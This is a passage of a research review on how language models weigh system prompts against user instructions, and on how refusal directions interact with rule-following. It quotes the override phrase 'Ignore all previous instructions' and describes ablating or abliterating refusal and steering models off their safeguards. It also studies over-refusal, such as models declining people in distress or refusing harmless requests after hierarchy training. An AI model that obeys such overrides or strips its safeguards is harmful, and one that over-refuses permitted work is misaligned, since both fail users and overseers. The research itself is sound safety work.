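Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of mutually exclusive constraints, such as answering in English or in Spanish, or using a bulleted or a numbered list. They put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, so that a preference for English could not be mistaken for obedience. They also varied the wording in both places, from a bare instruction to "Ignore all previous instructions". With 50 tasks and several control conditions, this came to 114,800 prompts per model. A program checked which constraint each answer followed.

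The constraints were easy on their own, and every model followed them more than 94% of the time when nothing opposed them. In the conflicts, the models followed the system prompt anywhere from 10% to 96% of the time. To measure how much the system prompt's position contributed, the researchers put both constraints into one user message and recorded how often the model followed the one that came first. Subtracting that rate from the rate of siding with the system prompt gives an authority effect:

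authority effect = (share of conflicts the system prompt wins) − (share the first constraint wins in a single message)

| Model | Authority effect | Conflict answers with refusal-style language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 4.5 |
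| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 6.9 |

In the three Gemma 4 models, the effect grew with model size. The two Llama models and Qwen gave an instruction less weight in the system prompt than at the start of a user message. When the user told the Llama models to ignore all previous instructions, they followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time. The position made no difference in Gemma-3-27B, probably because its chat template pastes the system prompt into the user's turn.

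Detecting a conflict did not determine which side the model followed either. Gemma-3-27B's answers mentioned the contradiction 34.3% of the time, but the model followed each side about equally often.

### Reading the outcome before the answer

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt least often, but its activations still predicted which side it would follow. At the last token of the prompt, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the classifier that used only surface features (the conflict, the wording on each side, and which constraint was in the system prompt).

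That baseline may be too low, because its classifier added up a separate weight for each surface feature and so could not learn how features combine. Suppose a model prefers bulleted lists to numbered ones no matter who asks for them. It then obeys the system prompt when that prompt specifies bullets and disobeys it when it specifies numbers. To predict this, a classifier has to consider the conflict together with which instruction is in the system prompt, and how the two combine differs from one conflict to the next. Activations can represent such combinations, so part of the 17-point gap may come from fixed format preferences rather than anything about authority. Adding those combinations to the baseline would show how much of the gap remains.

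The same method peaked at 0.951 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 in gpt-oss-20b, but only the Llama figure is clearly a prediction. The Qwen and gpt-oss peaks came from tokens of the answer itself, where an opening JSON bracket, for example, already reveals the result.

The probes also transferred poorly between categories of constraint, such as formatting and tone. In Qwen, average accuracy was 0.68 within a category but 0.50, which is chance, on a new one. In gpt-oss-20b, it was 0.65 within a category and 0.56 on a new one. If the probes had detected a general signal that the system prompt was taking precedence, they should have transferred better. Probes for instruction-following in general also transferred poorly between categories.

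### How accurate probes can point in different directions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three methods to find directions in Llama's activations that separate the same two outcomes. The difference in means, δ, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81. Correcting δ for Σ, the covariance of the activations within each outcome, gave Σ⁻¹δ, which reached 0.97. Logistic regression, which fits its weights directly to the labels, reached 0.92. Yet the three directions had low cosine similarity to one another.

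A two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. Suppose the average activation when the system prompt wins differs from the average when the user wins by δ = (10, 4). Within each outcome, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 5 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The corrected direction divides each difference by the variance:

Σ⁻¹δ = (10/25, 4/1) = (0.4, 4)

The corrected direction points almost entirely along the second coordinate, because the small difference there is more reliable than the large, noisy one in the first. If the activations are normally distributed, δ classifies about 88% of cases correctly and the corrected direction about 99%. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.46, and it can be much lower with thousands of dimensions.

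The direction that best predicts the outcome may be a poor one for changing it. To turn a typical user-following activation into a typical system-following one, an edit has to add (10, 4). Adding the corrected direction would mostly change the second coordinate. If later layers rely on the first, the model will still follow the user, even though the probe now predicts that it won't.

### Steering Llama toward the system prompt

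The steering experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and four conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each conflict was tested in both directions, which gave eight conditions of 96 answers each. Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted obedience only among coherent answers.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Obedience to the system prompt |
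|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Corrected difference in means | 0.156 |
| Probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

The corrected direction separated the outcomes best, but steering with it barely changed them, as expected from the two-dimensional example. Steering with the mean of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict, worked much better. A single probe trained on all four conflicts had a weaker effect than the mean, although it pointed in a similar direction. The comparison did not include the difference in means, which is the usual choice for steering.

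The mean may have worked because averaging cancelled what was specific to each conflict and left a general direction for obeying the system prompt. Alternatively, it may have combined four directions that are each specific to one conflict. If the four probes are perpendicular, their mean, scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with each of them, so adding it at strength 7 moves the activation 3.5 along every probe. The single-probe results also fit this second explanation. A probe that worked only on its own conflict could affect only two of the eight conditions and raise the overall score by at most 0.25, and the best single probe raised it by about 0.12.

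Holding out a conflict would distinguish a general direction from a bundle of conflict-specific ones. If the mean of three probes also made Llama obey the system prompt in the fourth conflict, the direction would have to contain something general. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the mean only on the four conflicts used to compute it. The poor transfer between categories in Qwen and gpt-oss-20b makes a bundle somewhat more likely.

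Steering had mixed results across conditions. It never got Llama to write JSON for the system prompt when the user wanted plain English, or past tense when the user wanted present. It worked well when the two instructions were swapped, so in these two conflicts it may have pushed the model toward its ordinary way of writing, whoever asked for it. The tense result is also less reliable because the checker counted any answer without past-tense verbs as present tense. One steered answer about saving money passed despite using the future tense, telling the user "You will not be able to go on vacation". The list and greeting conflicts are better evidence because steering raised obedience above 0.65 whichever way the instructions were assigned, which a fixed preference for one format cannot explain.

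The overall score of 0.530 also does not reflect some loss of coherence. Six of the eight conditions scored above 0.65, including four with reported scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67, so the average across conditions would be at least 0.59 even if the other two scored zero. The pooled score can be lower than that only if the coherence filter removed more of the answers from the conditions that responded best.

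### Authority from a role and authority from reputation

A model that ignores the system prompt may still defer to other kinds of authority. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested both kinds of deference in Llama-3.1-8B with 120,000 prompts, each containing two incompatible instructions about things like language or word count. In some prompts, one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In the rest, both were in the user's message, but one had more prestigious backing: a chief executive against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, or a majority of professionals against a minority.

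Zeng trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. The probe directions for the three social framings resembled one another, while the direction for system-user conflicts had a cosine similarity near zero with all of them. Zeng concludes that the two kinds of conflict are represented in distinct subspaces.

The evidence for that is thin, because probes for the same outcome can have cosines almost as low. The socially framed prompts also had a different layout, with both instructions in a single message. A more informative test would be whether a probe trained on social conflicts predicts which instruction the model follows in system-user conflicts.

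Zeng's other measurement splits the score of the answer's first token into contributions from each instruction's text. The system prompt contributed at least as much as the user's instruction in only 6.5% of system-user conflicts, while the majority view did so in 71% of consensus conflicts. The two instructions pushed the token's score in opposite directions more often in system-user conflicts than in consensus conflicts (25.6% against 16.4%). So the model seems to disobey the system prompt because the prompt's text has little influence on the answer, not because the model fails to detect the conflict.

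Zeng then tried to strengthen the system prompt with a steering vector, computed by subtracting the mean activation on system-user conflicts from the mean on consensus conflicts. The vector was meant to carry over the model's deference to the majority, but it had the same effect whoever gave the instruction. When one side demanded fewer than five words and the other at least 30, stronger steering shortened the answer, whichever side had asked for the short one. When one side demanded the word "like" at least ten times and the other fewer than twice, steering always made the model use the word more.

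Zeng describes this as amplifying instruction-following "in a role-agnostic way". The examples show that the vector ignored roles, but it is less clear that it amplified instruction-following. If it had, it should sometimes have favoured the longer answer or the rarer word, and it never did. The text was also becoming incoherent, with one answer repeating "I's like a genius" until it contained 339 uses of "like". Random vectors of the same size also shortened answers in one of the two assignments. With only a handful of prompts, general disruption explains the results at least as well.

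### Amplifying one instruction's text

If the system prompt loses because its text has too little influence, increasing that influence should help. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested this by editing what attention heads carry forward from each part of the prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt once and measure how much each instruction contributes to the first token of the answer through each attention head.
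2. Select the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's.
3. In those heads, multiply the content read from the system's instruction by 3.5 and the content read from the user's instruction by 0.25.

Obedience to the system prompt in simple conflicts rose from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 14.2% to 83.2% in Llama-3.1-70B. In a closely related test on Llama-3.1-8B, telling the model that it must always follow the system's constraint raised obedience only from 6.6% to 10.8%, and the same heads still favoured the user.

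This effect is much larger than that of steering along a single direction, but it does not show how a model decides whom to obey, because the researchers chose which text the edit would favour. They could also reverse the edit, so that the model followed the intern more often and the chief executive less. Editing every head worked as well as editing the selected ones, with 83.9% obedience, although it produced repetitive text 14 times as often. On this evidence, the selected heads are not a special circuit for priority, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

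The experiment supports a simple explanation of these failures. Llama can follow the system prompt's instruction, and it does so once that instruction's content outweighs the user's. This explanation doesn't require refusal, and the edit works on rules about language or length, which the model follows by answering differently rather than by declining to answer.

The edit's side effects are only weak evidence about refusal. When the user's message agreed with the system prompt, the edit changed Llama's average score on a broader benchmark by only 2 points. But the two safety categories, which test resistance to attempts to hijack the model or extract protected information, fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. Boosting the system prompt's text while suppressing the user's may disturb whatever the model uses to withhold information.

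### Why hierarchy training raises refusals

The main reason to suspect a link between the instruction hierarchy and refusal is the effect of training. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction hierarchy training, which fine-tunes a model on conflicts in which it should follow the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that this kind of training tends to raise refusal rates, and their own steering experiments also suggest a link. Steering with the corrected direction introduced refusals. Steering with the mean direction produced one answer that began with "Hello", as the system prompt required, then stated that the model couldn't engage in conversation, and then explained photosynthesis.

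A shared mechanism would explain this, but so would the training tasks. In many hierarchy tasks, a model must protect a password or avoid a banned word, and it can pass by refusing everything that looks similar. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) designed a training set for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prevent that shortcut. It includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that is not secret according to the system prompt, and the model fails if it refuses them.

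The researchers trained the model on different parts of the set. Higher is better in every column, including the one for over-refusal.

| Training tasks | Obeys the hierarchy | Avoids over-refusal | Helpfulness on safety-related requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.773 |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.613 |
| Also without single-constraint tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.751 |

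Leaving the over-refusal tasks out of training made the model refuse much more. Also leaving out the single-constraint tasks recovered over half of the loss in the over-refusal score and most of the loss in helpfulness. The single-constraint tasks include many of those about secrets and banned words, which a model can easily pass by refusing. The rise in refusals therefore seems to depend on what the tasks reward rather than being an unavoidable result of teaching a model to respect the system prompt. Training on all the tasks raised average obedience to the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% and eliminated over-refusal on tasks like those in training.

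The training carried over to safety, although none of the training tasks concerned harmful requests. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% after training. This could mean that the model had become better at applying whatever policy it was given, with no change to its built-in refusals. Guo and colleagues studied only behaviour, so examining the activations might lead to a different conclusion.

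The eight models in the table also give little support for a link between the authority effect and refusal-style language, with a correlation of about −0.25. The two Llama models followed the system prompt least and were among those that refused most. Eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the models differ in many other ways.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not run the obvious causal test, which would be to ablate Llama's refusal direction and repeat the 41 conflicts. If Llama still obeyed the system prompt as often as before, then following format and style rules would not depend on that direction.

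### An instruction that tells the model to engage

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a written instruction acts through refusal. It examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Refusing to engage can leave such a person without support. The researchers worked with clinicians to write a protocol that a developer might put in a system prompt. It tells the model to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and direct the person to help.

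They first computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything related to suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the direction sharply reduced those refusals. So the models were declining to talk to people in distress partly through the same direction they use to refuse harmful requests.

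The protocol also lowered activations along this direction. Goel and colleagues measured the average drop, g, then lowered the activations by g when the model did not have the protocol and raised them by g when it did. If the protocol reduced refusals by lowering these activations, the first change should also reduce refusals, and the second should bring them back.

The table gives results for a sample of Reddit posts chosen to contain many refusals. "Risk" is the percentage of responses in which a language-model judge found at least one problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

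| Condition | Phi-4-mini, refusals | Phi-4-mini, risk | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 35.3 | 44.7 | 34.0 | 48.2 |
| No protocol, drop imposed | 15.2 | 57.4 | 14.9 | 57.5 |
| No protocol, refusal direction ablated | 18.6 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 71.9 |
| Protocol | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Protocol, drop reversed | 10.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

In Phi-4-mini, the protocol seems to work partly through the refusal direction. Imposing the drop along this direction accounted for about 60% of the protocol's effect on refusals, while reversing it undid about 26%. Random shifts of the same size did not reproduce these effects. On the two other sets of posts, reversing the drop overshot, raising refusals above their level without the protocol (for example, to 47.0% against 37.4%).

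In Llama, by contrast, imposing the drop reduced refusals only about as much as random shifts did, and reversing the drop restored none. Holmov and colleagues had also found that random vectors make Llama-3.1-8B refuse less, so this model's refusals may be easy to disrupt. Its refusals to disclose clearly depended on the refusal direction, since ablating that direction almost eliminated them. Yet the protocol prevented refusals even after the researchers restored the component it had lowered, so it must have prevented them in some other way.

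The risk columns show that removing refusals without the protocol made the responses worse, because the model engaged, but badly. With the protocol, risk stayed below 4% even when reversing the drop brought some refusals back. Most of what the protocol asked for, such as naming the risk and offering accurate resources, therefore did not depend on the refusal direction. The part of an instruction about whether to engage can change refusal, but the rest seems to work by other means.

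### Format rules that keep refusal from forming

A rule can also affect refusal without mentioning it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared open-ended questions from a hazardous-knowledge benchmark with versions that required a fixed answer format. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open-ended questions but almost none of the fixed-format versions. For open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually through the layers. With the format rule, it did not build up, and Llama's activations along the refusal direction were close to those for harmless requests.

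The format rule suppressed refusals to the same extent in the system prompt and in the user's message, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the system prompt's authority. More likely, following the format commits the model to a kind of answer that rules out a refusal. If so, following the format and refusing compete to determine how the answer starts, and the two behaviours are connected without sharing a mechanism.

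To test for competition, the researchers ablated the attention heads that contribute most to the formatted answer in Llama. The probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. Some of that rise would happen even without competition, because next-token probabilities add up to 1. The ablation lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the lost 0.13 had to be spread over other tokens. Ablating random heads did not lower the probability of the correct answer, so it doesn't control for this effect. In Qwen3-8B, refusal did not return at all.

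### Topic limits set by developers

Topic limits would be the best test of whether system-prompt rules use the refusal mechanism. If a developer tells a banking assistant to discuss only banking, the assistant should refuse to answer a harmless history question. The response looks like a safety refusal, but the only reason for it is in the system prompt.

Models are not very good at keeping to the topic set by a system prompt. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 open-weight models system prompts for 21 assistants, each restricted to a particular topic. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.5% of on-topic questions but refused only 25.5% of off-topic ones, and only 1.6% when the researchers disguised them as on-topic. Qwen3-235B refused 99.3% of off-topic questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. Llama-3.1-8B normally refuses nearly all of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT,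 so a working refusal mechanism is not enough to make a model keep to a topic. Keeping to a topic may depend on a separate mechanism, or off-topic questions may fail to trigger the one that refuses harmful requests.

Earlier answers in the conversation also affect whether a model obeys the system prompt. After Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for undisguised ones fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Camassa and Shiller found a similar effect with format rules, which models often abandoned when the conversation already contained answers that broke them.

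Lei and colleagues also tried steering three models. They ran each model on on-topic questions under the real policy and under an inverted one, which told it to reject on-topic questions and accept off-topic ones. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a steering vector. Adding or subtracting it raised a combined score for accepting and refusing the right questions by 2.6 to 17.1 points. The vector is hard to interpret because the real policy calls for answering an on-topic question and the inverted one calls for refusing it, so the difference mixes "follow the real policy" with "answer this question". Adding the vector worked best in Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B, but subtracting it worked best in Ministral 8B, so it may not have had the same meaning in all three. The researchers chose the layer and strength by a search, and judging from the percentages, there were only about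 35 on-topic and 64 off-topic questions per assistant.

A literature search found no study that ablates a model's refusal direction and then tests its topic limits. The closest experiments are in *Refusal Steering* (2025) and *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025). *Refusal Steering* used steering, with no rule in the prompt, to make Qwen3-Next-80B refuse political questions. Refusals of these questions rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on other questions, but pushing toward 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too. It seems hard to steer a model toward refusing one topic without eventually triggering a more general tendency to refuse. *COSMIC* used a system prompt that told the model to refuse everything while selecting a refusal direction, but removed the prompt before testing the direction.

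A direct test could use the same harmless question under two system prompts, one that allows the topic and one that forbids it. Neither the question's wording nor its harmfulness could then explain a difference in activations. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses closely matched prompts to build separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harm, and the same method could build a fourth for topic limits. Researchers could then ablate the ordinary refusal direction to see whether the model still declines questions on the forbidden topic, and ablate the topic-limit direction to see whether it still refuses harmful ones.

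The answer may well vary by model. Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions mainly track the reason for refusing instead of the topic, and "the developer forbids it" is a different reason from "this is harmful". In Gemma-2-9B, an ablation that removed nearly all safety refusals left most refusals of ill-posed requests in place, so a system prompt's topic limits might also survive. In Qwen-7B, the same kind of ablation removed most refusals of both kinds, and could easily remove topic limits too.

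## What else changes when refusal is edited?

Removing refusal from a model also changes behaviour unrelated to harmful requests. In one experiment, models became more optimistic about stock prices, and in another, reasoning models became worse at mathematics and science problems. There is less evidence about other kinds of rule adherence, but the models in the stock experiment still followed a simple format rule every time. Most of the other side effects are hard to interpret, because general damage to a model can look like the effect of editing a shared mechanism.

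### Stock predictions without refusal

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two chat models with edited versions that another developer had published. "Abliteration" is an informal name for deleting a refusal direction from a model's weights. The models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have 26 and 30 billion parameters but use only about 4 and 3 billion per token, respectively.

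Each model played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a stock would rise or fall. The edited and unedited versions read identical prompts containing analysts' briefs and a debate about the stock. Each version made 5,400 bets (60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, 18 weeks, and five samples per company each week), for a total of 21,600.

Fafuła chose stocks because their weekly movements are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between versions would reflect the models' leanings rather than their skill. The unedited versions also completed all 10,800 of their bets without refusing, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

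Each answer also had to list two to four risks, state a confidence between 0 and 1, name an event that would reverse the bet, and include one sentence of self-criticism. In the table, entries that start with a plus or minus sign are changes, and the others give the values before and after the edit.

| Measure | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the stock would rise (percentage points) | +12.2 | +7.4 |
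| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Length of self-criticism (words) | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Valid JSON (%) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Listed two to four risks (%) | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Reversal event included a price or level (%) | 95 → 85 | 100 → 100 |

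Only the rise in optimism confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance. The rise appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose, so a rising market doesn't explain it. The word counts are exploratory, because Fafuła settled on the list of doubt words after the experiment began.

Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its bets with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%. The edited Gemma was no less decisive, since the five samples for a given stock and week agreed 91 to 95% of the time in all four versions. Fafuła argues that the edit did not simply remove a restraint on expressing opinions, because that should have made both models more confident.

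It is less clear that removing refusal makes models optimistic in general. There was only one edited version of each model, so the confidence intervals measure how much the results vary from week to week, not from one edit to another. Both edited versions came from the same developer, whose exact procedure is not fully public. Fafuła also did not test models with a random direction removed. If removing any direction were equally likely to raise or lower optimism, both models would become more optimistic one time in four by chance. The study used only one task, in Polish and with a single role, so it is unclear whether the shift would appear elsewhere.

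### Did the models still follow the format?

The format results are the most directly relevant to rule adherence. The prompt asked for one JSON object with eight fields, and both edited models returned valid JSON on the first attempt in all 5,400 of their answers. This is evidence against a single direction that makes models follow every kind of rule, because removing such a direction should have caused at least some failures.

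This test is narrow because nothing in the prompt conflicted with the required format. A model could write JSON out of habit even if its tendency to obey had weakened. That weakening would be more likely to show when the user contradicts the system prompt or when earlier answers have already broken the rule.

The edited Gemma model listed the wrong number of risks in about 3% of its answers, or roughly 160, which the unedited version almost never did. Its reversal events also became less specific, although the prompt asked for a concrete event and not necessarily a price. Fafuła considers instruction-following preserved, which is fair for Qwen, but Gemma may have lost a little of it. The experiment did not score how well either model kept to its role as research director.

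Tests of obedience to the system prompt can also mislead when a downloaded model differs from the original in more than the edit. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its system prompt, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. A researcher who missed the error could blame the removal of refusal for failures that the template caused. An earlier pilot had a similar problem because its edited and unedited models had been compressed by different methods.

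### Costs to reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their four reasoning models before and after ablating the refusal direction taken from the chain of thought. They used three benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (a mix of difficult reasoning problems). Scores fell after ablation in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score.

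The same ablation removed most refusals, as the table shows. The refusal rates come from 487 harmful or borderline prompts, and the rates of unfinished reasoning come from the 24 prompts that all four models normally refused. All figures are percentages before and after ablation.

| Model | Refusals | Unfinished chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 2.6 |
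| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 → 3.9 | 1.8 → 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 → 7.5 | 0.5 → 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 → 3.5 | 2.4 → 4.1 |

Some of the unfinished chains had become stuck in loops or turned into gibberish, but the increases are small, so these failures probably don't explain benchmark losses of up to 30%. They could explain more of the losses if the benchmark problems needed longer chains, which give errors more time to build up.

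Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general abilities. A more specific explanation is that the direction may partly track whether the model is solving a problem. They found it by comparing chains that led to refusals with chains that led to answers, and the model often discusses whether to help in the refusal chains but works through the request in the others. Ablating the direction could then disturb problem-solving even if refusal and reasoning have little else in common. The benchmarks don't include a comparison with a random direction, so they can't distinguish either explanation from general damage.

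### Steering one behaviour and measuring others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects more systematically in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used five methods to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured what else had changed on 18 datasets. They summarised the side effects as

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (score after − score before)² )

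where the sum runs over the n datasets that the edit did not target. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. It also gives large changes extra weight. If nine scores change by 1 point and a tenth changes by 30, the entanglement is about 9.5 points, so one badly affected behaviour can make an edit look broadly disruptive.

Suppressing refusal affected nearly everything the researchers measured. Most consistently, models became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations. Llama-3.1-8B also became more biased and worse at moral judgment, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed on either. Reblitz-Richardson had found the same contrast between these two models in a test of moral judgment.

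Reasoning was the exception, with an average entanglement below 2 points whichever behaviour the researchers steered. This seems to conflict with the losses in reasoning models, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

- Siu and colleagues discarded edits that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts, which would have removed many of the most damaging ones. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.
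- Their averages cover all five methods, and only two of the five were good at suppressing refusal. The other three may have had few side effects because they had little effect at all.
- The models gave short answers instead of long chains of thought, and models of this size do not score far above guessing on GPQA, so they had little to lose there.

The researchers also tried applying an edit only when a prompt resembled the ones it was meant for. For refusal, this kept side effects low without making the edit less effective. This is a useful safeguard, but it provides little evidence about shared mechanisms, because it limits side effects by leaving other prompts unedited.

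None of the 18 datasets tests whether a model follows format rules, obeys a system prompt or keeps to an assigned persona. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which includes IFEval among 11 measures of side effects. However, they steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B toward 500 concepts and did not try to remove refusal.

Their results give an idea of the side effects of steering when refusal is not the target. One of the strongest methods raised the average score for expressing a concept by 1.2 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but it also caused an average loss of 11 to 12% of the available range across the 11 measures. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the edit, and any steering method that expressed the concept more clearly than a written prompt also did more damage. A modest loss on IFEval after editing refusal would therefore not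 be surprising, even if refusal and format-following had nothing in common.

### Effects in both directions

Sycophancy is a useful case because researchers have edited it and refusal separately. Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering toward sycophancy generally made models give more harmful answers. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B.

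General damage is a poor explanation for the second result, because some of the other trait vectors made models safer. Depending on the trait, the share of harmful answers rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Whether the vector pointed toward or away from the refusal direction mattered more than how benign the trait sounded. For example, steering against LGBTQ rights made models refuse more, including on harmless requests, while steering toward self-awareness made them refuse less.

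With this kind of overlap, editing either behaviour can change the other even if the two depend on separate mechanisms. If the refusal and sycophancy directions have a negative cosine, ablating refusal from an activation with a positive refusal component raises the sycophancy component, and adding sycophancy lowers the refusal component. Finding effects both ways makes general damage less likely, but it doesn't show that the behaviours share a mechanism.

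The method in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* removes the part of a steering vector that weakens safety, and it could help tell these cases apart. If a sycophancy vector kept its full effect on sycophancy without that part, changing sycophancy would not require changing refusal.

### Ruling out general damage

Refusal is easy to weaken by accident. Holmov and colleagues found that random vectors weakened it in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be partly because the model already refused almost everything, which left little room for refusal to increase. Testing random edits on prompts that a model refuses about half the time, like those Joad and colleagues used, would show whether the edits favour compliance or just make decisions less predictable.

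A random direction is a fair control only if the edit is equally strong. Yang and colleagues made their control by shuffling the labels on their training examples and subtracting one group's average from the other's. In Gemma 2 2B, these vectors lowered fluency by 0.004 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.260 for ordinary difference-in-means vectors. But the averages of two random groups are nearly the same, so their difference is a short vector. Unless researchers scale it up to the length of the ordinary vector, the control mostly shows that a weaker edit has less effect.

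*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses a stricter design. It adds random vectors of the same size as the sycophancy vector and has a judge score sycophancy and coherence separately. It also swaps the order of the answer options, in case steering only makes the model more likely to pick "Agree".

Even a random vector of the right size may be too lenient a control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that SAE feature directions damaged unrelated tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, while random directions that distorted the residual stream equally did not. This is probably because later layers read from feature directions and are mostly unaffected by random ones. If so, a refusal edit could do more harm than a random edit simply because it removes something the model uses. A direction for an unrelated trait, such as cheerfulness,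 would be a better comparison. If removing it harmed format-following as much as removing refusal did, the harm would give no reason to think that refusal and format-following were specially linked.

Coherence checks matter because broken text can count as either success or failure. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the end-of-prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B, 39.9% of the outputs did not finish. The average compliance score was 0.562 with unfinished outputs counted as zero, and would be about 0.94 without them. A study needs to report both averages, because the lower one understates how thoroughly the edit removed refusal and the higher one doesn't reflect how badly the edit damaged the model.

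Damaging a model can make it seem to refuse fewer harmless requests, because gibberish doesn't count as a refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the methods that did the most harm on one of Yang and colleagues' measures also tended to do the most harm on others. The exception was refusal of harmless requests, which had a weak or negative relationship to most of the other measures. This might mean that refusal has its own mechanism, but gibberish from damaged models could also explain it.

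Reversing an edit helps distinguish its specific effects from general damage, which should make a model worse either way. Some weak edits slightly raised Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so those effects evidently depended on the direction of the edit and not just on the disturbance. Removing refusal is harder to test this way, because strongly adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse everything. Siu and colleagues tested only removal for that reason. Small edits in both directions would avoid the problem.

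The clearest evidence that two behaviours are separate is that each can be edited without changing the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests this in Qwen3-30B with sycophantic agreement, where the user is wrong, and genuine agreement, where the user is right. Steering either kind had little effect on the other, though the separation was less sharp when genuine agreement was steered. In longer conversations, steering sycophantic agreement had 13 times as much effect on how soon the model gave in to the user as steering genuine agreement did.

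So far, steering a model toward a format seems to affect refusal more than removing refusal affects format. Steering toward JSON weakened refusal in *Steering Externalities*, while removing refusal left JSON intact in Fafuła's experiment. A mechanism that both behaviours needed would not easily produce this pattern. Epifantsev and colleagues' results suggest that the behaviours compete over how an answer begins, which would explain the pattern better, because a model that has stopped refusing can still write JSON. However, *Steering Externalities* and Fafuła's experiment used different models and different kinds of edit, and Fafuła's format rule was easy enough that a moderate loss of obedience might not have shown.

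## Why can narrow training loosen many rules at once?

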